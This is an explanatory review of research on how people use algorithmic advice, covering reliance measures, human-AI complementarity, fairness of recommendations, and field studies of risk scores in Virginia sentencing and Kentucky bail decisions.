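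In this model, whether a machine's advice improves a person's estimates depends on how much of the machine's information the person already has. The advice always helps on average if the overlap is less than half, but a weak machine makes the estimates worse if the overlap is greater. Suppose the overlap is 70%, and the person's own information is as precise as the general knowledge they started with. Advice from a machine half as precise as the person raises the average squared error from 0.500 to 0.512, while advice from a machine that matches the person's precision lowers it to 0.489. Once the machine is about 6% more precise than the person, its estimates alone are more accurate than those the person makes with its advice.

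Amin and colleagues study accuracy, not fairness, but counting convictions twice could also affect groups unequally. If one group has more recorded convictions because the police watch it more closely, judges who make this mistake will overstate that group's risk more than other groups'.

Finally, the law may forbid an agency to use race or gender in a score, even where using them would reduce the disparity in final decisions. Such rules make sense for an automated system, since leaving out group membership reduced the disparity in the example to zero. They also protect people from officials who would use group averages as an excuse, a danger that is missing from a model in which the employer means well. But an agency that follows these rules should not assume that its officials ignore group membership just because its software does.

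### The test with maths scores

Gillis and colleagues registered an experiment in November 2022 to test the idea on people. Participants were American adults recruited online. Each saw up to 12 profiles of people who had taken a six-question maths test and guessed how each had scored. The profiles gave age, gender and whether the person had a four-year degree. Payment depended on the squared error of the guesses, so participants would earn most on average by reporting their best estimate.

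Everyone also received an average score from other test-takers, and the experiment randomly varied whose scores went into it. There were six conditions, in three pairs:

| Test-takers in the average | Group-blind version | Group-aware version | Planned participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | All genders together | Same gender as the profile | 125 + 125 |
| Same age range | All genders together | Same gender as the profile | 375 + 375 |
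| Same age range and degree status | All genders together | Same gender as the profile | 125 + 125 |

The two sets of profiles were identical except that the genders were switched, so differences in age or education could not explain a gap between the guesses for men and women. The researchers predicted that gender-specific averages would raise guesses for women relative to guesses for men.

In the abstract of a later talk, Gillis (2025) said the experiment confirmed that leaving out protected characteristics can have unintended consequences for fairness, but gave no figures for the size of the effect.

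Even a clear result would apply more easily to some settings than others. The participants earned money for accuracy and would never meet the test-takers, so they had little reason to act on dislike. This makes the experiment a reasonable test of whether information corrects mistaken beliefs about men and women. But a manager choosing colleagues, or a judge who fears bad publicity, has other things to gain or lose, so the experiment can't show how often mistaken beliefs cause disparities in real decisions.

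### Advice that cannot widen the gap

A developer rarely knows whether officials are mistaken, hostile or inclined to ignore the software. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023), in *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, therefore look for recommendations that cannot make final decisions less fair than they were before, whichever recommendations the official follows. They also criticise Gillis and colleagues on these grounds, because choosing between their possible remedies, which include disclosing group information and withholding advice, requires knowing how the official will react.

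Suppose a loan officer approves 80% of good borrowers in group A and 60% in group B. A new tool recommends approving 90% of good borrowers in both groups, so it satisfies equality of opportunity, the true-positive part of error-rate parity. If the officer follows it only for group A, the approval rates become 90% and 60%, and the gap grows from 20 points to 30. A tool that recommended approving 70% in both groups would be safer, because the gap would shrink to 10 points whether the officer followed it only for group A (70% and 60%) or only for group B (80% and 70%).

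Ge and colleagues prove a general version with two conditions. The gap between the groups must be no larger in the tool's recommendations than in the officer's own decisions. For every type of applicant, the tool must also recommend approval in the disadvantaged group at least as often as the officer already grants it there, and in the advantaged group no more often than the officer already does. If the officer already treats the groups equally, the only advice that meets both conditions is to keep deciding the same way, since any other advice could open a gap if the officer followed it for only one group.

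The safer tool in the example would turn away some good borrowers in group A whom the officer now accepts. Ge and colleagues show that it can be impossible for recommendations to be at once fair in isolation, safe under every pattern of compliance and more accurate than the unaided person. They suggest that a developer may sometimes do better to give up fairness in isolation. In a simulation with sentencing records from 170 Virginia judges, recommendations that met their safety condition did well on accuracy and fairness.

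The approach needs good records of how each official decided before using the tool, and it guarantees only that things won't get worse. The worst case may also be unlikely. A bank that knew its officers followed nearly all recommendations could reasonably choose a tool that would help group B more.

### When a person and a model do better together

People often defend keeping a human in the loop by arguing that a person and a model will catch each other's mistakes. Researchers call it complementarity when the two together are more accurate than either alone. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) study when this can happen. They divide cases into types and assume that, for each type, the combined error lies between the person's error and the model's.

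In one example, doctors grade a disease from 0 to 5. The figures are average errors, measured in grades, and the two types of patient are equally common.

| | Doctor alone | Model alone | Weight on the doctor | Doctor with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 25% | 0.44 |
| Type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 75% | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 50% | **0.45** |

The combination is more accurate because the doctor relies on the model where the model is better, and on their own judgement where that is better. In another example the average errors are the same, but the model's error and the doctor's error each vary less between the types, and the doctor relies on the less accurate of the two for each type. The combined error is then 0.79, which is higher than the doctor's error alone.

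Let *pᵢ* be the share of cases of type *i*, *wᵢ* the weight on the person, and *hᵢ* and *aᵢ* the errors of the person and the model. When the model is at least as accurate as the person on average, the combination beats both if:

$$\sum_i p_iw_i(h_i-a_i)<0$$

Complementarity can't occur if the model is at least as good as the person on every type of case, because no term in the sum is then negative. It also can't occur if the person gives the model the same weight every time. A policy of having judges give the score half the weight in every decision would therefore rule out complementarity in this framework, although it might still improve on the judges' own decisions.

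Trusting whichever party is more confident isn't safe, even when both are calibrated. Suppose a judge and a model each estimate the risk of 100 defendants, using only the values 80% and 40%.

| Judge's estimate | Model's estimate | Defendants | Would offend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 40 |
| 80% | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 80% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 40 | 20 |

Both are perfectly calibrated. Of the 50 people the judge puts at 80%, for example, 40 would offend. If each predicts an offence for anyone above 50%, each is right about 70 people. Following whichever is more confident, or averaging the two estimates, gets only 60 right, because both methods predict an offence whenever the two predictions differ.

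Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that any fixed rule for turning two parties' calibrated estimates into yes-or-no predictions will sometimes do worse than the less accurate party, unless it essentially always follows the same party. The exception is when a calibrated party is completely certain, because nothing the other knows could then change the answer. An agency could give one party the decision and let the other correct only obvious errors.

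The theorem applies when nobody has evidence about how the two sets of estimates relate, so collaboration may still help when such evidence exists. A court with the records in the table could see that nobody offends when the judge and the model disagree, and a rule based on that would classify 80 people correctly. Collecting such records is harder in practice, partly because the court can't see what detained people would have done if released.

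*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) reports that human-AI teams fail to beat their best member in 70% of studies. It proves that a team that combines answers according to confidence cannot beat its best member once the correlation between the human's and the AI's errors reaches a certain threshold.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, focus on cases where the person and the machine disagree. If the final answer always matches theirs when they agree, the combination beats both exactly when two conditions hold. In disagreements where the final answer is the person's, the machine must be wrong more than half the time, and in those where it is the machine's, the person must be wrong more than half the time. The combination beat both in three of seven clinical datasets.

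In the other four sets, the machine was more accurate than the clinicians. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong machine can discourage people from correcting it, but their counts point to a different explanation. Across the four sets, clinicians kept their answer 86% of the time when they were right and the machine was wrong, and 66% of the time when they were wrong and the machine was right. They seem to have lost more accuracy by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice. However, all four sets used a simulated machine, and clinicians may treat a real one differently.

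Average accuracy can improve while some cases get worse. In the example with the doctors, the error for type 2 patients rises from 0.35 to 0.46 once the doctors have the model. Donahue and colleagues prove that if the combination beats both the person and the model on average, at least one type of case does not improve on the unaided person. For each type, the combined error lies between the person's and the model's. If every type improved, the model would have to be better than the person on every type, and the combination could not beat the model.

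How much this matters for fairness depends on how the two types are distributed across groups. If all type 2 patients belonged to one ethnic group, that group's average error would rise while the other's fell. If every group had an equal mix of both types, each group's average error would fall from 0.75 to 0.45.

Combining the person's judgment with the model's can also narrow or widen the gap between types. In the example, the gap falls from 0.80 for the doctor alone to about 0.02. But in another of Donahue and colleagues' examples, with three types, the combination is more accurate than either party and still has a slightly larger gap than both, 0.84 compared with 0.80 for the person and 0.83 for the model. They prove that the combination's gap can't exceed both of the others if, of the two types where the combination does best and worst, the person is at least as good as the model on one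 and the model is at least as good as the person on the other. To check this condition, a hospital or court would need to have measured the errors of the person, the model and the combination separately for each type of case.

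## When people follow, ignore or selectively use advice

To explain those errors, a hospital or court would also need to know how much its staff rely on the model's advice, and in which cases. Researchers study this mainly through experiments, because an experiment lets them give some people advice about a case and have others judge the same case without it.

### Measuring reliance

Suppose a judge puts a defendant's risk at 30%, sees a score of 50% and settles on 42%. The judge has moved 12 of the 20 points towards the score, so the judge's reliance on it is 0.6. If *h* is the person's own estimate, *m* is the model's and *f* is the final one, reliance is:

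$$w=\frac{f-h}{m-h}$$

Reliance is 0 when a person ignores the advice and 1 when they adopt it fully. Neither is a mistake in itself. For example, someone whose own predictions are much less accurate than the model's should rely on it heavily.

People can err by trusting a machine too much (automation bias) or by trusting advice more when it fits their beliefs about a group (selective adherence). *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes two other patterns. In algorithm aversion, people discount an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it does better than the human alternative. In algorithm appreciation, they tend to give an algorithm's advice more weight than the same advice from a person.

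Each pattern needs a different comparison to reveal it.

| Pattern | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Automation bias | Errors with wrong advice and errors with no advice, among people who have evidence against the advice |
| Algorithm aversion | Reliance before and after people see the algorithm make a mistake |
| Algorithm appreciation | Reliance on identical advice labelled as an algorithm's or as a person's |
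| Selective adherence | Reliance on identical advice about people who differ only in their group |

How often people's decisions match the advice doesn't show whether they follow it, ignore it or use it selectively. A judge who never looks at the score may still make decisions that match it 80% of the time, because the decisions and the score both depend on the defendant's record.

In one pair of experiments, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, and the researchers concluded that there was no automation bias. But this comparison tests algorithm appreciation, a preference for algorithmic over human advice, more directly than automation bias, since participants could have trusted both sources too much. The second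 experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants tended to follow a prediction of low performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert, so replacing the algorithm with an expert would not have prevented this.

### How reliance changes the gap between groups

Suppose a recruiter rates job applicants from two groups out of 100. Without help, the recruiter would give each group an average of 50, while a model gives each an average of 60. The recruiter's reliance on the model is 0.5 for group A but only 0.2 for group B, so the final averages are 55 and 52. Neither the recruiter's own ratings nor the model's favoured a group, so the whole gap of 3 points comes from uneven reliance.

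If the recruiter relied on the model equally for everyone, both groups would average 55. But equal reliance can still pass on a disparity that is already in the model. If the model's averages were 60 for group A and 50 for group B, a reliance of 0.5 would produce final averages of 55 and 50, which is half the model's gap. A recruiter who adopted every rating would pass on all 10 points, and one who ignored the model would pass on none. With equal reliance, the final gap is:

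$$(1-w)\times\text{the person's own gap}+w\times\text{the model's gap}$$

Automation bias is most harmful when the model itself has a large disparity. When the person is more biased than the model, relying more on the model will narrow the gap between groups, and algorithm aversion will preserve it.

People also have to rely equally on harsh and lenient advice, or groups with the same average score from the model can end up with different average ratings. Suppose the recruiter would rate everyone 50 without the model, and always adopts a lower rating from the model but ignores a higher one. The model rates everyone in group A 50, and rates half of group B 40 and the other half 60, so both groups average 50. The recruiter's final ratings average 50 for group A but 45 for group B. Because the recruiter followed the same rule for everyone, an auditor who looked only for prejudice against group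 B would miss the cause.

### Lay people with risk scores

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) measured how much people relied on risk scores in a simulated pretrial setting. They recruited 554 people online and asked each to estimate, for 25 defendants, the chance that the defendant would miss court or be arrested if released. Some participants also saw a score from a model about as accurate as those used in American courts. Both groups judged defendants from the same set of 500, so Green and Chen could compare the average estimates for each defendant with and without the score.

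Average reliance was 0.61. With a 50% cut-off, the score reduced participants' false positive rate from 17.7% to 14.8%, but the rate for the model alone would have been 10.1%.

When the score was lower than people's unaided estimates, reliance was about 0.6 for both black and white defendants. When it was higher, reliance was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. Participants were therefore more willing to accept a higher score for a black defendant, as selective adherence would predict. The effect on the estimates was small, with higher scores raising the average by 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants. The difference in reliance appeared only where the score was about 10 points above the unaided estimate.

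Participants also went above the score in 30% of their predictions about black defendants, compared with 22% for white defendants. Race had no significant effect on these departures once Green and Chen accounted for other characteristics. Participants tended to go above the score for people with more arrests, convictions and missed court dates, and black defendants had more of these on average. They seem to have counted this evidence twice, since the score already reflected it.

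People usually can't correct such habits unless they notice them. Green and Chen found that more confident participants did slightly worse, and that people's ratings of the model's accuracy were unrelated to how well it did on the defendants they saw. The second result is less surprising, because participants saw only 25 defendants and did not learn what happened to them.

That experiment measured predictions. In a second experiment, described in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) also asked people to make decisions. Each of the 2,140 participants considered either pretrial detention or government loans for home improvements. In each setting, some participants estimated risks and others made decisions, and a random half of each group saw a risk score.

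In the pretrial setting, the score reduced the detention rate slightly more for white defendants (from 38.7% to 35.9%) than for black defendants (from 47.7% to 45.5%). Green and Chen report that the racial gap grew from 8.8 to 10.4 percentage points, although the rates they give for each group imply a smaller increase, from 9.0 to 9.6.

Green and Chen attribute the wider gap to people giving more weight to estimated risk when they saw the score. These people were about 6 percentage points less likely to detain someone with an estimated risk of 30%, and about 9 points more likely to detain someone at 60%. Black defendants had higher estimated risks on average, so they benefited less from the change. This could happen even if participants responded to risk in the same way for both groups.

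For loans, the score reduced the average estimate of an applicant's risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3%, which should have led to many more loans. But the rejection rate rose slightly, from 22.1% to 23.1%. Green and Chen conclude that the score made people less willing to accept risk, and estimate that the rejection rate would otherwise have fallen to about 15%.

A simpler possibility is that the people making loan decisions mostly ignored the score. Green and Chen inferred how risky these deciders thought each applicant was from the estimates of other participants. Those participants had two reasons to pay attention to the score, because they had to give a percentage in the same form and earned a bonus for accuracy. The deciders had neither reason. If they had ignored the score completely, their rejection rate would also have stayed at about 22%. Green and Chen used separate groups because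 asking deciders about risk could itself have made them more cautious, but asking for their estimates after the last decision might have avoided that problem.

### Overriding the wrong advice

Organisations often let staff correct an algorithm, assuming they will fix its worst mistakes. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested this in an online experiment where 292 participants chose between advice from an algorithm and advice from another person for a prediction task. Participants preferred the algorithm 66% of the time, although the two were equally accurate. This preference, known as algorithm appreciation, rose by 7 percentage points when participants could adjust the recommendation afterwards.

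Participants were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate, and letting them adjust the recommendations made decisions less accurate overall. This may be because the cases an algorithm gets wrong also mislead the person checking it, so its worst mistakes look plausible.

Counting overrides does not show whether officials override the right recommendations. Suppose 20 of every 100 recommendations are badly wrong, and two officials each override 20. The first overrides the 20 bad ones, while the second overrides 2 bad ones and 18 good ones. Both have an override rate of 20%, but the second has left 18 serious mistakes in place and probably added some more.

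In a blog post about the experiment, Sele and Chugunova say that the result probably depends on how reliable the algorithm is, how expert the monitor is and whether the monitor can examine the information behind the recommendation. The experiment shows that having the power to intervene doesn't mean someone will use it well, though it doesn't show that human monitors always make things worse.

### Two scores for the same applicant

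The participants in these experiments had little or no experience making such decisions. Lee and colleagues instead studied professional admissions officers at a selective American university during the 2022 admissions cycle. The officers read each application alongside a score from 1 to 10, based on a model's estimate of the applicant's chance of admission. They could use the scores to decide which applications to read first, but no score led automatically to admission or rejection.

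Lee and colleagues used the same method to train two models, one on the previous year's applications and the other on the previous two years'. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, a random draw determined which model's score the officers saw. This let the researchers compare higher and lower scores without deliberately giving anyone a score from a worse model.

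The two scores differed for 14,305 applicants, by about two points on average. Showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Larger gaps did not consistently produce larger effects. Among 3,561 applicants who had a 9 or 10 from at least one model, for whom a score might matter most, the estimate was slightly negative.

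This is good evidence that the officers didn't simply follow the score, but weaker evidence that the score had no effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, and only about 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score. An effect at the top of that range, though small in percentage points, would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

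The experiment also can't show whether the officers gave the score any weight. They may have ignored it, or used it but treated a difference of a point or two as unimportant, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. Both models were trained to predict admission, so admission rates would have risen with the scores even if no officer had looked at them. The rise that Lee and colleagues cite when they call the scores consequential therefore doesn't show that officers used them. A third group of applications with no score would have shown whether having one made a difference.

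The model with two years of data gave scores about half a point higher on average to applicants from underrepresented minorities and to applicants who would be the first in their family to attend college. If officers had followed the scores closely, some of these applicants could have lost a place under the other model. Lee and colleagues found no significant effect of the displayed score for either group. For underrepresented minorities, however, the estimate was 1.6 percentage points with a standard error of 1.2, so the experiment can't rule out a sizeable effect.

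Other institutions may see different results. Lee and colleagues note that reviewers may respond more to a score if they lack expertise or discretion, or if their employer rewards them for complying. They cite *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), in which Wilson, Sim and colleagues report that biased recommendations from language models alter people's hiring decisions. A consistently biased model is also a harder test for human reviewers than two models that disagree in both directions. An admissions officer who gave each score a little weight would help some applicants and harm others, whereas a recruiter who gave the same weight to a model that always favoured one group would pass on part of its bias every time.

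### Explaining a model's unfairness

If people can't tell when advice is biased, perhaps software could warn them. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* tested this with 48 American lay people, with equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women. They decided whether to grant parole to fictional candidates. The researchers built the candidates' profiles from COMPAS data and adjusted them so that race and sex were unrelated to criminal history or reoffending.

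Each participant made decisions without help, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus an explanation, in varying orders. The explanation was a chart showing how biased the AI supposedly was, which group the bias harmed and which facts contributed to it. The researchers used no real model. They balanced the recommendations to be right no more often than chance and generated the charts with random numbers.

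For each participant, the researchers measured the difference in accuracy between black and white candidates, ignoring its direction. The average gap fell from 26.6 percentage points without help to 16.7 with AI advice and 11.1 with the explanation. The gap between male and female candidates fell by a similar amount.

But participants made 8 decisions without help, 16 with AI advice and 32 with the explanation. Without help, each person judged only four black and four white candidates, so a single answer could change the gap by 25 points. With the explanation, each person judged 16 of each, so a single answer could change it by only about 6. People who treated everyone alike would therefore seem to become fairer only because they made more decisions.

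Participants were right about 60% of the time in every condition, so we can estimate the size of this effect by assuming that each person had a 60% chance of being right about any candidate, whatever the candidate's race. The last column below uses this assumption.

| Condition | Decisions per person | Reported racial gap in accuracy | Gap expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 8 | 26.6 points | About 27 points |
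| AI advice | 16 | 16.7 points | About 19 points |
| AI advice and explanation | 32 | 11.1 points | About 14 points |

Chance alone would produce a fall about as large as the one in the experiment. The researchers say they ran a simulation beforehand and found that the unequal numbers of decisions made no significant difference. That is hard to reconcile with these figures. An experiment with the same number of decisions in each condition would show whether the unequal numbers mattered.

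Another result has a similar weakness. The researchers report that the average participant's parole denials became more accurate, with the share of denied candidates who went on to reoffend rising from 45% without help to 63% with the explanation. But half of the candidates reoffended and participants were right 60% of the time, so more than half of all the people they denied must have been reoffenders. The 45% figure probably comes from averaging percentages for individuals who denied parole to very few people.

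The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that the explanations made decisions fairer. People agreed with the AI 59% of the time without the explanation and 57% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants also found the software harder to use with the explanation. However, the experiment was a poor test of whether such warnings could work, because the advice was useless whether or not the chart described it as biased. A better test would use a model with a known bias and check whether people corrected that bias in the cases it affected.

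### Showing uncertainty, deciding first and training

Software could also show how uncertain a score is. An admissions officer who sees a 7 might give it less weight if the screen also showed that a similar model had given the applicant a 4. Lee and colleagues did not test this; their officers saw one score, without a range or a warning, and did not know which model it came from. A university could test whether displaying uncertainty changes decisions by showing some officers the score alone and others the score with a range.

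Showing a model's uncertainty could also lead people to rely on it more for some groups than for others. If the model has less data about one group, its uncertainty ranges for that group will usually be wider, and a sensible reader will rely less on those predictions. This would protect the group if the model underestimates it, but would also deny the group some of the benefit if the model corrects the reader's own prejudice.

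A different approach is to make people record their own judgement before they see the advice. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, ran two experiments in which people judged defendants and received support from a supposed AI system either before or after giving their own judgement. Incorrect support affected people's judgements, so the order matters most when the system is wrong.

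Deciding first may protect people from bad advice, but it may also make them ignore good advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, that people in an earlier experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues changed their predictions in only 7% of cases when they saw an algorithm's advice.

In Green and Chen's first experiment, 156 participants described how they had used the score. Of these, 58 said they made their own judgement first and then considered the score, while 79 started from it. The two groups were equally accurate. The ten who followed the score completely did best, and the nine who ignored it did worst. Participants chose their own strategies, so other differences between them could have affected these results. Still, there was no sign that judging first improved predictions, and the results don't show how it would affect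 final decisions.

There is even less evidence about training. In Green and Chen's second experiment, participants who were shown the score had first read about the model's purpose, training data and accuracy, and had to answer questions to show that they understood the task. They still did not seem to notice how their decisions changed. They expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than people who had not seen the score, although Green and Chen's analysis suggests that they gave risk more weight. The short tutorial evidently did not prevent this. Longer training might, but testing it would require comparing the decisions of people assigned to the training with those of people assigned to none.

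### What lay people can tell us about professionals

Most of these experiments used members of the public because they are cheap to recruit and their mistakes don't harm real defendants. Green and Chen give two reasons to take the results seriously. First, professionals share many of the same weaknesses. Judges show cognitive and racial biases in experiments, and financial professionals are more susceptible than lay people to some framing effects, where the way a choice is presented changes the decision. Second, lay people in earlier experiments used risk scores in ways that resembled judges' behaviour in court.

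Green and Chen describe an experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to incarcerate a poor defendant and less likely to incarcerate a wealthier one. This suggests that uneven responses to advice are not limited to amateurs. But the judges may have responded this way without using the advice selectively, either by changing their estimates of the two defendants' risk or by giving risk more weight for both.

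Courtrooms also differ from experiments in the information available. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that lay participants usually see a short list of risk-relevant facts, presented the same way for every case. A judge also has information such as victims' statements and the defendant's demeanour. Some of this can reveal that a score is wrong, and some is a distraction. An experiment that leaves it out could underestimate a judge's ability to correct a model, or how often the judge will wrongly override it.

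Feedback can also distort comparisons between human and algorithmic predictions. In an experiment by Dressel and Farid, lay people predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. But participants learned immediately whether each prediction was right, and people in later experiments without that feedback did considerably worse. A judge, by contrast, may not learn for months what a released defendant did.

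Judges, unlike these participants, also risk public criticism for their decisions. This could make them rely on a score more, because it gives them an excuse, or less, because they have to defend the decision themselves. An experiment with lay people can't show which effect is stronger.

Lay experiments are therefore better at finding possible problems than at predicting how large those problems will be in a particular workplace. If hundreds of ordinary users misread a new display in the same way, a court has good reason to fix it before using it on defendants. Even if they use it well, the court needs to test it with its own judges. Green and Chen recommend running lay experiments first and studying experts afterwards, because many people may already have been affected by the time data from real use reveal a problem.

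## What courts and child protection agencies did with risk scores

Much of the hope for risk scores in court comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which simulated an algorithm deciding, in place of judges, whom to release before trial. It estimated that crime could fall by up to 24.7% with no change in jailing, or jailing could fall by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

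A simulation compared judges' decisions with those of an algorithm that ranked defendants by risk and jailed the riskiest. Suppose judges jail 300 of every 1,000 defendants, and 100 of the people they release commit a crime. If the algorithm also jailed 300 people, it could at best reduce the 100 to about 75. Alternatively, it could jail only about 174 people without raising the figure above 100. The simulation also suggested that racial disparities in jailing could shrink at the same time.

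Courts that adopted scores generally left the final decision to judges. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) warned in a brief on Kentucky and Virginia that the effects of these tools would depend on how judges used them. Field studies have since found effects ranging from no detectable benefit to a drop in the number of injured children.

### Sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, mainly drug offences, larceny and fraud. The state wanted judges to divert low-risk people from jail or prison to alternatives such as probation. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied the results in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*.

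The main method compares people who were eligible for a score with people who were not, before and after courts adopted the tool. If sentencing became tougher across the state for some other reason, that should affect both groups, so any extra change in the eligible group probably comes from the tool.

Judges responded to the score but often rejected the tool's recommendation. In the *Online Appendix* (2023), Stevenson and Doleac report that people just above the low-risk cut-off received sentences about 1.75 months longer than people just below it, when the average sentence was 10.7 months. The two groups had almost the same risk, so the recommendation probably caused the difference. But according to Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 draft, judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion.

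Some judges may have had no alternative programme to send people to. *Risk and Resources*, an interview study with 24 participants, identifies the local availability of these programmes as one influence on how judges used the score. Many places could be needed, since Garrett and Monahan report in *Judging Risk* that 46% of eligible offenders scored as low risk in 2016.

Overall, Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable gain in public safety and no reduction in incarceration. They estimate that the share of eligible people who went to jail or prison rose by 1.0 percentage point (standard error 0.9) and the share convicted of a new felony within three years rose by 0.8 points (standard error 0.5). Neither change is statistically significant, but a large drop in reoffending is unlikely, because the 95% confidence interval for new felony convictions runs from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of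 1.8. When they use six or eight years of data instead of four, reoffending rises by about one point and the increase is statistically significant. Over a longer period, though, other changes are more likely to have affected the two groups differently.

The judges' departures from the score varied with defendants' age and race. Among defendants with the same risk score and the same recommended sentence under the guidelines, and after allowing for differences between judges, those under 23 received sentences about 23% shorter than older defendants, and Black defendants received sentences about 13% longer than other defendants.

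Courts have long sentenced young people more leniently, because they tend to regard them as less culpable. But youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so a judge who is lenient with a 19-year-old often has to override a high score. This is a mistake if the only aim is to prevent crime, but it may be the right decision if punishment should also reflect blame, which the tool leaves out. It is much harder to find a legitimate aim that would explain the longer sentences for black defendants, although judges may have known relevant facts that are missing from the data. The tool had no detectable effect on racial disparities in sentences across the state.

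Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had followed the recommendations strictly. The results depend on what the low-risk group would have received instead.

| Simulated rule | Change in incarceration rate | Change for under-23s relative to older people |
|---|---|---|
| No jail or prison for any low-risk defendant | −19 points | +12 points |
| The same, but 12 months in jail where the guidelines recommended prison | −7 points | +8 points |

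Either rule would have achieved the state's goal of incarcerating fewer people, but most of the benefit would have gone to older defendants, because fewer young people score as low risk. When judges made the final decisions, young defendants' incarceration rate rose by only four or five percentage points relative to that of older defendants. The first rule would also have lengthened black defendants' sentences by about 18% relative to everyone else's, while the second would have had no clear effect on that gap.

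Even if judges had always followed the score, crime might not have fallen much, because the score was a weak predictor. Its AUC was 0.58, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Stevenson and Doleac built a more complex model with many more facts about each person, including race, and reached only 0.59. They suggest that people convicted of similar low-level offences are hard to tell apart. The simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues covered defendants facing a wide range of charges, which gave an algorithm more differences between people to use in its predictions.

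A later study of the same tool, covering more than 50,000 convictions, sounds more favourable. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) reports that the tool's recommendations shortened jail terms by nearly a month on average and made low-risk people more likely to avoid incarceration, by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. This is compatible with Stevenson and Doleac's results, since judges can be more lenient with people below the cut-off while sentencing people above it more harshly.

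The Tulane researchers also found that about 14% of people reoffended when the judge accepted a recommendation for an alternative punishment, compared with 25.7% when the judge rejected it and chose incarceration. Tulane University presents this as a sign that following the advice made reoffending less likely. But the judges may have jailed people who looked more dangerous in ways the score missed, in which case part of the gap would come from the judges' ability to spot risk.

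### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Virginia introduced the score and the recommendation together, so it is hard to tell which changed judges' behaviour. In Kentucky, judges could already hear a defendant's risk level before a state law of June 2011 introduced recommendations based on it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses this sequence as a natural experiment.

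Kentucky judges usually set bail by telephone, within a few minutes. A court officer describes the case and gives the defendant's risk level, which comes from a checklist of 12 questions. A total of 0 to 5 points means low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The judge hears the level but not the points. The 2011 law recommended "lenient bail", meaning release without payment, for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the checklist stayed the same.

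The cut-off was an ambitious policy choice. About 90% of cases fell below it, although judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32%. Albright calculates that legislators would have applied the recommendation to scores below 4, instead of below 14, if they had wanted it to match existing practice.

Soon after the law took effect, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who got lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, an increase of roughly half, while the share for high-risk defendants hardly changed. To isolate the effect of the recommendation, Albright compares defendants just below and just above the boundary between scores of 13 and 14. Before the law, those just below it were already 6.5 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail, partly because judges heard "moderate" instead of "high". After the law, the difference was 12.7 percentage points. Because 16% of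 people with a score of 14 got lenient bail, the additional 6.2 percentage points are an increase of about 40% relative to that rate.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored, so part of the 6.2 points could come from judges who had only just started to consider it. Albright checks this at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same on both sides. The results there suggest that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, Albright estimates that the recommendation had an effect of between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30 to 40%.

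Another check looks at people charged with a misdemeanour who had no risk points. A judge hardly needs a tool to see that these people are low risk, yet their rate of lenient bail also rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

### Recommendations as protection from blame

The recommendation affected judges who already knew the risk level, so it did more than tell them about risk. Albright's explanation is that it changed how much blame they would face for a mistake. Judges risk public blame mainly for releasing the wrong person, since needless detentions stay hidden. After the law, Albright told McKay (2025) in *Who decides?*, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

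In Albright's model, a judge weighs two costs to their own reputation. Let *m* be the chance that the defendant will miss court or be arrested after lenient bail, and *B* the blame the judge would then face. Let *d* be the chance that money bail would keep the defendant in jail, and *C* the cost to the judge of detaining someone. The judge sets money bail when:

$$mB>dC$$

For example, suppose *B* is 10, *C* is 2 and *d* is 50%. The judge will demand money from anyone with more than a 10% chance of misconduct. If the recommendation halves the blame to 5, that threshold rises to 20%. A defendant with a 15% chance of misconduct would now go home without paying, even though the judge's estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

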